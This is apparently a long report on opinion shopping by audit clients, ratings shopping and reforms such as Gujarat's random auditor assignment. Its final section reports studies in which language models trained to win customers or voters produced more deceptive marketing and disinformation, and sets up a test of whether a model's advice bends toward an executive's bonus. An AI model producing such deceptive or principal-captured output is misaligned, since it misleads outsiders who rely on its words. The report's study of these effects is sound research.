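Nobody can observe the opinion that a company would have received if it had chosen differently, so the method estimates it from other companies with similar accounts. If companies that switch auditors have good prospects that don't yet appear in their accounts, new auditors may rightly give them better opinions, and the method will wrongly attribute the improvement to the switch.

Last year's opinion can also lead a company to switch auditors for reasons other than opinion shopping. Company A might leave because its managers are angry, or because its investors want a better auditor. Unless the third step controls separately for last year's opinion, these departures will look like opinion shopping.

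Even if companies choose the auditor more likely to give a clean opinion, that auditor may be right. *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes a company that switches because it honestly thinks its auditor is too strict from one that wants an auditor who will give in to pressure. Lennox's method can't separate the two, so later researchers have checked whether the accounts or opinions turned out to be wrong.

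### Going-concern warnings and later failures

The same four researchers later studied about 3,560 American companies in financial distress, meaning they had made a loss or their operations had used more cash than they brought in. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) summarises the results, which cover nine years and 11,628 company-years. The researchers classified 57% of the companies as opinion shoppers. Of the shoppers, 16% received going-concern opinions, compared with 28% of the others.

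To reach the 57% figure, the researchers counted a company as a shopper if its choice to keep or switch auditors matched the pattern that reduced its estimated chance of a warning. Most companies keep their auditor in any given year, and many of those that fit the pattern may never have thought about the opinion, so the figure doesn't measure how many companies deliberately sought a lenient auditor.

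The evidence from bankruptcies is more worrying. Among 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the opinion shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19% of the others. In those cases the auditor had given investors no warning. That isn't always a mistake, since some companies fail suddenly, but it is hard to see why sudden failures would be so much more common among shoppers.

The harm seems to come from companies that switch auditors. *Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion* reports more missed warnings and more restatements among shoppers that changed auditors, but little sign of either problem among those that stayed. The researchers suggest that a new auditor gives in to the client more easily because it still has to recover the cost of learning the client's business. By DeAngelo's reasoning, that cost is sunk and shouldn't matter. It seems at least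 as plausible that a new auditor knows less about the client, or that a company willing to bear the expense of switching may have more to hide.

In their earlier working paper, Choi and colleagues found that companies that switched auditors to get a better opinion also paid their new auditors higher fees. They interpret the higher fees as an inducement to compromise. But an auditor might charge a troubled client more because it expects extra work or a lawsuit.

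### Asking for another partner

A company can also ask its audit firm for a different partner, much as banks asked Moody's for different analysts. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) tested whether this works in China, where the partners in charge must sign the audit report, so outsiders can see when they change. Chen and colleagues applied Lennox's method to 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012 and found that companies got better opinions by changing partners.

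They also compared the partners' records. When a company's audit opinion improved after it changed partners, the new partner had usually been more willing than the old one to give clean opinions. This makes it less likely that the improvement came only from the company's recovery. The companies that shopped for opinions also reported less reliable earnings, which is hard to explain if they were looking for a more accurate partner.

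Companies had more success at opinion shopping when they were important to the audit firm's income, and less when the firm was a partnership rather than a corporation. Partners usually have more of their own money at risk when a colleague makes a mistake, so they have more reason to resist.

Opinion shopping may depend heavily on local conditions. Chen and colleagues describe China as having fierce competition for audits, a low risk of lawsuits, and weak quality control within audit firms, which lets partners apply different standards. In Spain, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) found in *Opinion-shopping* that companies got better audit opinions by changing audit firms but not by changing partners.

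### When a new office is a better one

Companies also move between offices of the same audit firm, and the evidence here is more favourable to them. In *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality*, Feng Chen, Jere Francis and Yu Hou applied Lennox's method to American companies from 2000 to 2015 and found that companies improved their going-concern opinions by changing offices. The effect was stronger when the new office was larger or specialised in the company's industry.

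These companies also had higher-quality earnings than companies that didn't shop, and they tended to choose offices that issued few false warnings. The researchers conclude that the companies wanted auditors who understood their business. An article from the Smith School of Business, *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?*, gives the example of a financial institution in Alberta that chose an auditor in Toronto, Canada's financial centre, for its expertise. Hou said the researchers hadn't expected this motive to dominate.

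A low rate of false warnings is weak evidence of skill on its own, because an office that never warned anyone would have no false warnings. The earnings result is more convincing, because if companies were moving to offices that let them distort their accounts, their reported earnings should have become less reliable. Moving to a specialist office also makes sense for a company that a generalist has misunderstood.

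Moves between firms may still do more harm than moves between offices of the same firm. Offices of one firm share a name, legal risk and procedures, so a lenient office can damage the others, which gives them some reason to keep it in check. When a difficult client moves to a separate firm, nobody at the old firm has that reason to restrain the new auditor. However, American companies don't have to disclose a change of office, which would make it a convenient way to shop quietly. Hou thinks they should have to disclose it.

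### Higher profits after a switch

DeFond and colleagues looked for evidence of opinion shopping in companies' accounts instead of in auditors' opinions. They studied changes in accounting estimates, which companies must disclose in a footnote along with the effect on profit. Suppose the manufacturer has $100 million of new machines and expects them to last ten years. It deducts $10 million a year from profit for wear and tear. If it decides the machines will last 15 years, the deduction falls to about $6.7 million, and annual profit before tax rises by about $3.3 million, although nothing in the factory has changed.

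The sample covered 1,809 auditor switches by 1,528 American companies between 2004 and 2015. DeFond and colleagues read the footnotes to separate changes that management chose from those that depended on an outsider, such as a court or tax authority. They then compared up to three years before each switch with up to three years after.

| Type of change in estimates | Before the switch | After the switch |
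|---|---|---|
| Management's choice, raising profit | 82 | 180 |
| All others | 157 | 167 |

Only the changes that management chose and that raised profit became much more common. Their average size also rose, from 1.1% of the company's assets to 2.2%. The second row is important because, if new auditors had simply taken a fresh look at old estimates, changes of every kind should have become more common, including ones that lowered profit.

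The later results suggest that many of these changes were unjustified. Compared with similar changes made before a switch, they were associated with a 6-percentage-point higher chance that the company would later have to correct overstated profits, against a sample average of about 5%. Stock returns were also about 26 percentage points lower. Among distressed companies, the changes were associated with a 15-percentage-point lower chance of a going-concern warning, so favourable accounting treatment may also have helped some companies get a clean opinion.

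Swisher Hygiene, one of the companies in the sample, cut its 2011 depreciation by $1.6 million by assuming its assets would last longer. The SEC later charged it with fraudulent accounting in six other areas that year. DeFond and colleagues see changes in estimates as the visible part of a wider problem at such companies.

Companies tended to switch to auditors whose other clients raised profits in this way more often, which suggests that they chose those auditors for their leniency. But DeFond and colleagues acknowledge that managers may have fooled the new auditor while it was still learning the business. A new finance chief might also have changed both the auditor and the estimates for unrelated reasons.

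If opinion shopping caused all of the extra changes, it caused only about one in 20 switches. That estimate excludes every other accounting treatment a company might shop for, so the true share could be much higher.

Companies with aggressive accounting may leave their auditor before receiving a bad opinion. *The impacts of aggressive accounting choices on auditor changes* (2025) examined American companies from 2002 to 2018 and found that those with aggressive accounting were more likely to switch auditors after favourable opinions. Some may have wanted to leave before their auditor objected, but an auditor uneasy about the accounts might also have encouraged them to go.

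### Internal controls and local competition

The most direct evidence that competition between auditors makes opinion shopping easier concerns internal controls, the checks a company uses to prevent errors in its accounts. Since 2004, auditors of larger American companies have had to give an opinion on these controls. An auditor must issue an adverse opinion if it finds a "material weakness", meaning a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a serious error. If it finds only a "significant deficiency", it can issue a clean opinion. Honest auditors can disagree about which category a problem belongs in, and investors have few other ways to learn about it.

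Newton and colleagues applied Lennox's method to 11,361 company-years from 2005 to 2011 in which the company began the year with a Big Four auditor. Companies received adverse opinions in about 4% of those company-years and dismissed their auditors in 322. Overall, they tended to keep or dismiss their auditor depending on which choice reduced their risk of an adverse opinion.

Newton and colleagues then divided the sample into more and less competitive local markets, using the Herfindahl index and the two measures of the gap between an auditor and its closest rival. On their main measure of opinion shopping, they found significant evidence of it in the more competitive markets under all three measures of competition, and none in the less competitive ones. We would expect this if companies need a willing rival auditor nearby before they can shop for an opinion.

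Opinion shopping also appeared in less competitive markets under an alternative measure, so competition seems to make it easier but is not necessary for it. The evidence was weaker for companies that moved from one Big Four firm to another. Much of the leniency may therefore come from smaller firms, which have less reputation to lose.

The study's model of dismissals controls for an earlier going-concern warning but not for an earlier adverse opinion on internal controls. Other researchers have found that companies with adverse opinions are more likely to dismiss their auditors and hire better ones, so the method could misclassify some of these companies as opinion shoppers.

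The timing of the dismissals partly answers this objection. A company that wants a better auditor after last year's bad opinion has no reason to wait, but one shopping for a favorable opinion needs to know what its current auditor will say this time, which usually becomes clear only in the second half of the year. On the main measure, Newton and colleagues found opinion shopping among the 85 companies that dismissed their auditors in the third quarter or later, but not among the 237 that did so earlier. Late switchers were also more likely to move to a firm outside the Big Four (54%, against 33% of early switchers).

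Switching auditors at the last minute can still go badly for a company. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork* found that companies that changed auditors in the final phase of an audit were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion from the new one, and that their share prices fell further after the change. These companies were riskier to begin with, so switching may still have helped them. But the result suggests that many new auditors are willing to give bad news to a client they have just won.

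Newton and colleagues found no shopping for going-concern opinions after 2002, which seems to contradict the study of distressed companies. The results probably differ because of the samples. Fewer than 1% of the companies in Newton and colleagues' sample had received a going-concern opinion the year before, so most had no reason to shop for a better one.

Opinion shopping may also help explain why some auditors give no warning before a company has to correct its accounts. Newton and colleagues separately examined 1,124 company-years in which the accounts were wrong but nobody had reported a material weakness, and again found signs of shopping. But opinion shopping does not seem to explain why reports of material weaknesses fell from 629 in the first year of the requirement to 141 in 2011. Newton and colleagues found about as much shopping early in the period as later, so better controls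 or less thorough audits are likelier causes.

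## Reforms that change who pays, who chooses and who checks

A company can shop for an opinion only because it chooses its own auditor, so one reform is to let someone else choose. The best test of this idea comes from pollution control in India, where researchers simultaneously changed who picked the auditor, who paid and who checked the work.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has made highly polluting factories hire an outside firm to audit their emissions every year. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the wastewater and boiler smoke, and send a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The scheme already had several safeguards that reformers recommend elsewhere. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no team could audit more than 15 factories, and no firm could audit the same factory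 more than three years in a row. The regulator could also ban auditors who filed false reports.

But the factories chose the auditors, and they shopped for a low price. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

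The experiment covered all 473 factories that needed a private audit in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years. For these factories, they chose each auditor at random and paid 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever the report said. Staff from engineering colleges, which could not audit these factories themselves, repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

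Near the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise checks under both systems so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the factories' actual emissions. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit on airborne particles, and they placed 73% just under it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The surprise checks found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. They also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to please the client had no reason to hide a very clean reading, so many auditors had probably written down a safe number without measuring anything.

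| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put just inside the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that surprise checks put there | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as legal, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

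Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a fall that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and most of it was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This pattern arose because honest reports made a difference only where factories expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

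The estimate for pollution is less secure than the estimate for false reports, because a few factories under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, since the same factories had bad records and other high readings. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, but their figure for the cost of cutting pollution is incomplete.

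### Which of the changes mattered

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat readings, because every factory under the new system got all three. Testing each change alone would have required many more factories. Some of the changes would probably fail alone. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would attract work even if inspectors repeated some readings. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or share it with the factory. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory bill has a reason to invent readings, even if the factory didn't choose the auditor.

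The bonus for accuracy began a year after the rest of the new system. Reported pollution at factories under that system had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. Nothing similar happened under the old system. The bonus probably made auditors more truthful, but the researchers had also just shown them how the formula scored their first-year readings, and learning that their accuracy was being measured may have had its own effect.

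Repeat readings may also work when the client chooses and pays the auditor, though the evidence is weaker. Once surprise repeat readings began at factories under the old system, auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at those factories. This was not part of the randomised comparison, but it is encouraging for regulators who cannot stop companies from choosing their own auditors.

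Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. The factory still pays, but software picks the auditor and the fee is fixed, so the factory can't use the payment to influence the report. J-PAL gives no estimate of how accurate audits have been under the statewide scheme. Duflo and colleagues warned that the results might fade, for example if the people doing the repeat readings began to collude with the auditors.

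The repeat reading is the hardest part of the experiment to copy in finance. A second team can sample the same chimney ten days later and get a number that is hard to dispute. Accountants can recount the manufacturer's stock, but a second team may honestly disagree with the first about how many customers will fail to pay, and nobody can check a ten-year bond rating within ten days. Random assignment and fixed fees are easier to transfer.

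### Assigned auditors in South Korea

South Korea has tried assigning auditors to many companies. According to Asia Business Daily's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System*, the country had already made companies replace their auditors every six years, but large frauds continued, especially in shipbuilding and construction. Under rules in force since 2019, covered companies choose their own auditor for six years, and the regulator then chooses one for the next three, according to the accounting researchers Kim and Kim.

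Kim and Kim found that the new system was associated with better financial reporting. Their main measure was how much companies smoothed their profits from year to year, and other measures gave the same result. The Korean Accounting Association's results, reported in Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*, are harder to interpret because the changes came in 2019, the year before the assigned auditors arrived. That year, discretionary accruals fell to about zero at companies due for an assigned auditor, and auditors tended to correct more of the accounts.

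Companies argue that this shows the benefit came from the prospect of a new auditor, so the regulator doesn't need to choose the replacement. That is plausible, because an auditor who expects someone else to go through the files soon has a good reason to put them in order. But a company that chooses the replacement can pick a firm that won't look very hard, which may be why the old six-year rule achieved so little. The same reforms also set minimum hours for audits and tightened the rules on internal controls, so the coming change of auditor may not have caused the benefit.

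Regulators can also assign an auditor to a company that shows certain warning signs, and the evidence is mixed here too. The association found no sign of better audits at companies assigned an auditor for breaching financial criteria. *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* (2020) concluded that assignment may improve audits of companies that try to manage their earnings. Companies assigned an auditor because of warning signs are often already in trouble, so it is hard to find similar companies to compare them with.

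A laboratory experiment by Mayhew and Pike (2004) avoids that problem. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Choi and Kallapur, 2021) cites it as the only earlier exception to a shortage of research on the conflict created when clients hire and fire their auditors. Either managers or investors chose the auditor in the experimental markets, and auditors compromised their independence significantly less often when investors chose. Real shareholders are more numerous and less attentive than investors in a laboratory, so simply giving them a vote may achieve less.

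The Korean reforms have been expensive. The average audit fee rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million won about five years later, according to a survey by the listed companies' association, which represents the companies that pay, cited in Asia Business Daily. Longer audits account for part of the increase, but companies also complain that they must accept whatever fee an assigned firm demands. Gujarat avoided this problem by fixing the fee in advance, which is easier for standard pollution tests than for the audit of a shipbuilder. In 2023 the Korean regulator considered extending free choice from six years to nine, or cutting the assigned period from three years to two, but eventually kept the original terms.

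### The plan to assign raters

The United States came close to adopting a similar system for structured finance. In 2010 the Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board with a majority of investor representatives. The board would have chosen which agency first rated each new security, though the arranger could still have bought more ratings from other agencies.

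The final Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the financial crisis, instead required the SEC to study the idea. Under the U.S. Code (2010), the SEC was then to set up a system that kept the issuer, sponsor and underwriter from selecting the rating agency. But the SEC could choose a different system if it would serve investors and the public better, according to Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*.

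SEC staff finished the study in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, they described the costs and benefits of three options: assigning rating agencies, strengthening an existing rule on sharing data, or changing how the agencies are paid. They recommended a roundtable as the next step. The SEC held one in May 2013 but has not introduced an assignment system.

Assigning agencies at random would have worked well against ratings shopping. In the earlier example, the highest of three honest ratings was 0.85 notches too high on average. The assigned agency's rating would be right on average, and buyers would always see it, even if the arranger published a more flattering one beside it. The arranger also couldn't threaten to give the first rating job to another agency, which would have removed much of the pressure on S&P and Moody's staff before 2008.

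Having the board assign work to agencies would have done less to prevent honest mistakes. An agency with a guaranteed share of the work has little reason to improve its models, and S&P's managers already saw no point in paying for improvements when the firm rated over 90% of mortgage securities. The board could have given more work to accurate agencies, but even overly generous mortgage ratings look accurate until house prices fall.

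Even so, there was a good case for trying assignment in this market, because a few large arrangers had so much power to switch agencies. Assignment would change much less for ordinary company bonds, which Moody's and S&P rate whether or not the borrower pays.

### When investors pay

When investors pay for ratings, the rater has no borrower's fee to consider. When S&P switched to charging issuers in the 1970s, its ratings rose to match Moody's, mainly for bonds where the conflict of interest was sharper. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that borrowers paid and one that investors paid. The gap between the two was wider where the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. That pattern is hard to explain by borrowers simply giving better information to the agencies they pay.

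Xia's later study suggests that a small investor-paid agency can improve a large rival's ratings. Xia thinks concern for its reputation made S&P stricter about companies that Egan-Jones, the investor-paid agency, covered. If that is right, a regulator would only need enough investor-paid coverage to make the other agencies worry about their reputations, and wouldn't have to make the whole industry charge investors.

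Somebody still has to pay for that coverage, however, and investors can still share ratings without paying. Relying on a particular firm is also risky, as the history of Egan-Jones suggests. Egan-Jones says it warned of trouble at Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers before the older agencies did. According to the SEC, it is now one of the two agencies that issue most of the private ratings on American insurers' investments, and a 2024 study found its ratings more optimistic than others. Its customers had changed from investors who wanted a warning to parties that gain from a generous grade. Like the audit firms in Gujarat, it may have behaved differently because its incentives were different.

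In 2013 the SEC barred Egan-Jones from rating government and asset-backed securities as a registered agency, after finding that it had overstated its experience in its application. In March 2026 the SEC said the firm's application to return raised questions about its resources "to consistently produce credit ratings with integrity", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026). The SEC later rejected the application.

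### Upfront fees and compulsory disclosure

Less drastic reforms let clients keep choosing their raters but change when clients pay and what outsiders can see. In June 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with Moody's, S&P and Fitch under which arrangers of mortgage securities would pay for an agency's initial review whether or not they used its rating. The agencies also agreed to disclose which securities they had reviewed.

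Bolton and colleagues' model supports this combination of upfront fees and disclosure. But an upfront fee only removes the incentive to inflate a rating to earn that fee. An arranger that brought S&P nearly $18 million a year could still take its next deal elsewhere. The agreement also never had a proper test, because hardly anyone was issuing new mortgage securities of this kind by the time it took effect.

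Disclosure is a better answer to ratings shopping, because an investor who knows that a borrower approached three agencies can discount the best rating. In 2009 the SEC proposed requiring companies that sell securities to the public to disclose any preliminary ratings they had obtained, but it never adopted the rule. The European Union requires agencies to disclose which borrowers and securities they have reviewed, even when the borrower then hires another agency. Investors can therefore see that an agency looked at a deal and didn't rate it, but they still have to guess whether the agency was too strict or too expensive.

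The SEC's main attempt at reform was to help rating agencies check one another. Under its rule 17g-5, amended through *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2009), an arranger that hires an agency to rate a structured finance product must make the data it gives that agency available to other registered agencies on a password-protected website. A rival could then publish a stricter rating if the hired agency's was too generous.

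The rule gives rival agencies the information but no good reason to use it. Rating a complicated security is expensive, nobody pays for an unsolicited rating, and it may offend an arranger who could become a client. Kane (2020), who ran the SEC office that supervises the agencies, acknowledged in *The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings and NRSRO Regulation* that the SEC had received comments suggesting that the programme wasn't meeting its goals. Kane asked whether agencies should also be able to use the data for published commentary. Commentary would cost them less than a full rating, but it would still annoy the arranger.

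Another part of rule 17g-5 limits an agency's dependence on any one client by barring it from issuing a rating for a client that provided 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. The threshold is too high to have prevented what happened before 2008. If 12 arrangers shared 80% of S&P's mortgage business equally, each provided less than 7% of its mortgage revenue and a much smaller share of its total revenue. The limit is more likely to affect small agencies, and the SEC gave KBRA a temporary exemption from it.

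Agencies must also publish default rates for each grade and explain each rating to everyone entitled to see it. For a private rating, that means only a few investors.

### What happened when liability increased

The Dodd-Frank Act made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies. To bring a fraud claim, an investor now only had to allege facts suggesting that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly. The act also removed an exemption that had kept agencies from being treated as experts when an issuer quoted their ratings in a prospectus. Experts can be liable for errors in a prospectus unless they show that they took reasonable care.

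The agencies responded to the second change by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required ratings in the prospectuses of many asset-backed securities, so new public sales of these securities almost stopped in July 2010. Within days the SEC said it would not act against issuers that left the ratings out, and it later extended that assurance indefinitely, so the strictest part of the reform had little practical effect.

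Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that after the act, agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, meaning speculative grades for companies that didn't default within a year. Bond and share prices reacted less to downgrades, which suggests the downgrades carried less information. The changes were larger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and where Moody's and S&P therefore had more reputation to protect.

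The result makes sense given who can sue. An investor who loses money on an overrated bond may have a claim, while a borrower that pays too much interest because of a harsh rating usually has none. An agency can reduce its legal risk most easily by lowering its ratings, which takes no better analysis. But the act applied to every agency at once, just as the economy was recovering. When defaults fall, a larger share of speculative-grade ratings become false warnings even if rating standards stay the same, and Hung and colleagues found that S&P had been getting stricter for years. The study is good evidence that tougher liability didn't make ratings more accurate, and weaker evidence that it made them worse.

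An Australian case shows how liability could encourage better analysis. In 2006 S&P gave a AAA rating to notes created by the bank ABN Amro. The notes were a heavily leveraged bet on the creditworthiness of large companies. Local councils in New South Wales bought about A$16 million of them and lost over 90% of what they invested. In 2012 the Federal Court found that no reasonably competent agency could have given that rating. Among other errors, S&P had accepted the bank's figure for how much the market fluctuated, which was about half of what past prices implied.

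S&P's appeal failed in 2014, in *ABN AMRO v Bathurst Regional Council*. The court held that S&P owed the investors a duty of care even though it had no contract with them. S&P's liability was limited, unlike the liability Cardozo had feared, because only people who bought the notes could claim, and they could lose no more than they had paid. Liability for most structured securities is limited in the same way, although the total can run to billions of dollars. A company's audited accounts may influence a much wider range of people.

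A negligence claim like this one depends on whether the agency did its work competently. An agency can protect itself by checking the bank's figures, and gains nothing by lowering a sound rating a notch. That seems a better incentive than a general increase in legal risk, though one extreme case is weak evidence of how courts would handle ordinary mistakes. European Union law also lets investors claim damages from rating agencies, but only for intentional or grossly negligent infringements.

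### Audit inspections

Congress had already passed similar reforms for auditors after Enron collapsed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let independent directors choose the auditor, limited the consulting that audit firms could do for audit clients, and ended the profession's supervision of itself. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least every three years.

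Independent directors have not ended opinion shopping. Newton and colleagues found signs of it between 2005 and 2011, and DeFond and colleagues found that profits rose after auditor switches as late as 2015. Audit committees were formally in charge in both periods. Neither study compares companies with and without such committees, so the committees may still have reduced opinion shopping.

The evidence for inspections is better. For years, some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of US-listed companies. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared these auditors with those in countries that allowed inspections. The auditors who could expect an inspection gave more going-concern opinions and reported more material weaknesses, and their clients manipulated profits less. The two groups of countries differ in other ways,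 but the result fits the evidence from Gujarat, where auditors reported more truthfully once they thought someone might check their work.

Inspections also seem to have driven weak firms out of the market. DeFond and Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small audit firms that stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 act. They found that these firms had done worse work than the small firms that stayed, and that their former clients received more going-concern opinions from new auditors.

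But an inspection finding does little if nobody acts on it. BF Borgers failed every inspection for two years and kept its clients until the SEC shut it down. Inspectors found serious faults in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46% the year before. They choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A fault in an audit doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong.

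### Compulsory rotation

Compulsory rotation is meant to weaken the bond between auditor and client. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of it in 2002, but Congress required only the partners in charge to rotate and let the firm stay. Since 2016, the European Union has required listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, although member countries may allow up to 20 if the company puts the audit out to tender halfway through. Britain has kept the 20-year limit and the tender requirement.

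Limits this long do little to reduce the value of a new client. In the earlier example, a client that brought a profit of 10 a year indefinitely was worth 100 to its auditor. If the yearly profit stayed the same, a 20-year limit would reduce that to 85 and a 10-year limit to 61. As the limit approaches, the auditor has fewer future fees from that audit to protect, and in the final year it has none. Aier and colleagues suggest that it may also put in less effort by then.

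The new auditor doesn't yet know the business. Italy has required rotation since the 1970s, and Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that reported earnings there were less reliable in the first three years after a change of auditor than in later years. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reports, and South Korea's six-year rule did not end its accounting scandals. Rotation alone seems a poor substitute for changing who picks the next auditor.

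### Oversight in 2026

The SEC still examines every registered rating agency each year and published its latest report in April 2026. Kane credits these examinations with improving how the agencies are run. In 2011 every agency had failed to follow its own rating procedures in some respect, but by 2013 examiners saw a clear improvement. The SEC was partly judging its own work, and its finding concerns compliance more than accuracy. The law bars the SEC from regulating rating methods, so examiners can't object to a lenient standard that an agency applies to everyone. They can object only when an agency departs from its published standard, as S&P did with commercial mortgages in 2011.

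American policy also still treats competition as part of the solution. Congress listed competition, accountability and transparency as aims of the 2006 law that opened up registration. The SEC counted 11 registered agencies in June 2026, one more than at the end of 2024, but the three largest take about 91% of the industry's revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law favours no way of paying for ratings, even though entrants that charge borrowers and entrants that charge investors seem to affect their rivals in opposite ways.

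In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate left the plan out of the final law. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises rating agencies, and the Financial Reporting Council inspects the audits of listed companies. The construction company Carillion collapsed months after its auditor had approved its accounts, and an official review in 2018 then recommended replacing the council with a stronger regulator. Successive governments accepted the idea, but Parliament has not passed the law needed to create the new regulator.

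## AI agents that serve paying principals

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can write messages, use software and make decisions for its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The principal usually pays the company that provides the model. Other people act on what the agent writes, although they didn't hire it and can't see its instructions. This makes them outsiders, like investors who read a credit rating.

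### Where outsiders rely on an agent's words

Suppose the manufacturer uses AI for three jobs. A sales agent describes the manufacturer's machines to a prospective buyer. A finance agent prepares the figures a bank wants to see before it lends. A model assesses the factory's safety, and the manufacturer publishes the assessment as the verdict of an impartial system.

The buyer knows that the sales agent works for the manufacturer and will discount its praise, as people do with any advocate. But the buyer still depends on it for facts that are hard to check before delivery, such as the grade of steel in a part. Similarly, the bank expects the forecasts to favor the borrower, but it also expects last year's sales figures to be true. In both cases the agent does the work of the manufacturer's own staff, and nobody considers a sales team or a finance department independent.

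The safety assessment does the job of a rating or an audit opinion. It helps the manufacturer only if readers believe that the model would have reached the same conclusion for any client. The record of raters and auditors is therefore a good guide to such assessments, but a much weaker guide to agents that openly sell or bargain. Unlike an assessor who finds a blocked fire exit, a sales agent can reasonably keep quiet about some relevant facts, such as a competitor's merits.

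A bank that receives thousands of tidy, machine-written loan files may stop asking who prepared them and start treating the figures as if someone independent had checked them.

### Training a model to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train a model to win over an audience. They used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters. In the sales task, the model read an Amazon product description and wrote competing pitches. Twenty simulated customers, played by another language model, chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning pitches. A second version of the training also taught it to predict the customers' reasons. They repeated the experiment with election candidates' messages and social media posts about news stories. They used a separate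 model to look for false or harmful content.

According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. In absolute terms, the trained Llama model won about 56% of contests against its untrained version, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. That increase would mean about three more misleading pitches over the 1,024 products in the test set.

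| False content, as a share of messages | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Trained on customers' reasons too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, elections | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Llama, social media | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, social media | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |

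Qwen's social media posts contained nearly three times as much disinformation after the second kind of training, while the rate of disinformation in Llama's posts fell by up to 29%.

Some of the headline comparisons are also less direct than they look. For elections, the summary pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. In the sales task, training on winning pitches raised Qwen's misrepresentation by more than half but barely helped it win customers, so the false claims can't have helped sales much.

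Still, false content increased in most cases even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou didn't vary the number of competitors, so their experiment is better evidence about training for approval than about competition. The audience, not a paying client, rewarded the false claims, so letting outsiders choose an agent may do little to keep it honest if they can't check what it tells them.

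### Changing only whom the model reports to

The auditor's problem is closer to the one in *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026), which tested whether a model's advice shifts with the person it answers to. In the scenario, a company's chief executive gets a $250,000 bonus if operating income reaches $9.8 million. The model must recommend how much to spend on a research programme, a marketing campaign or new equipment. Cutting research or marketing would raise this year's operating income, so cutting either could secure the bonus in the half of the trials where the company was about to miss the target by $30,000. Cutting the equipment purchase would not raise it. In the other half of the trials, the company was going to reach the target without any cuts.

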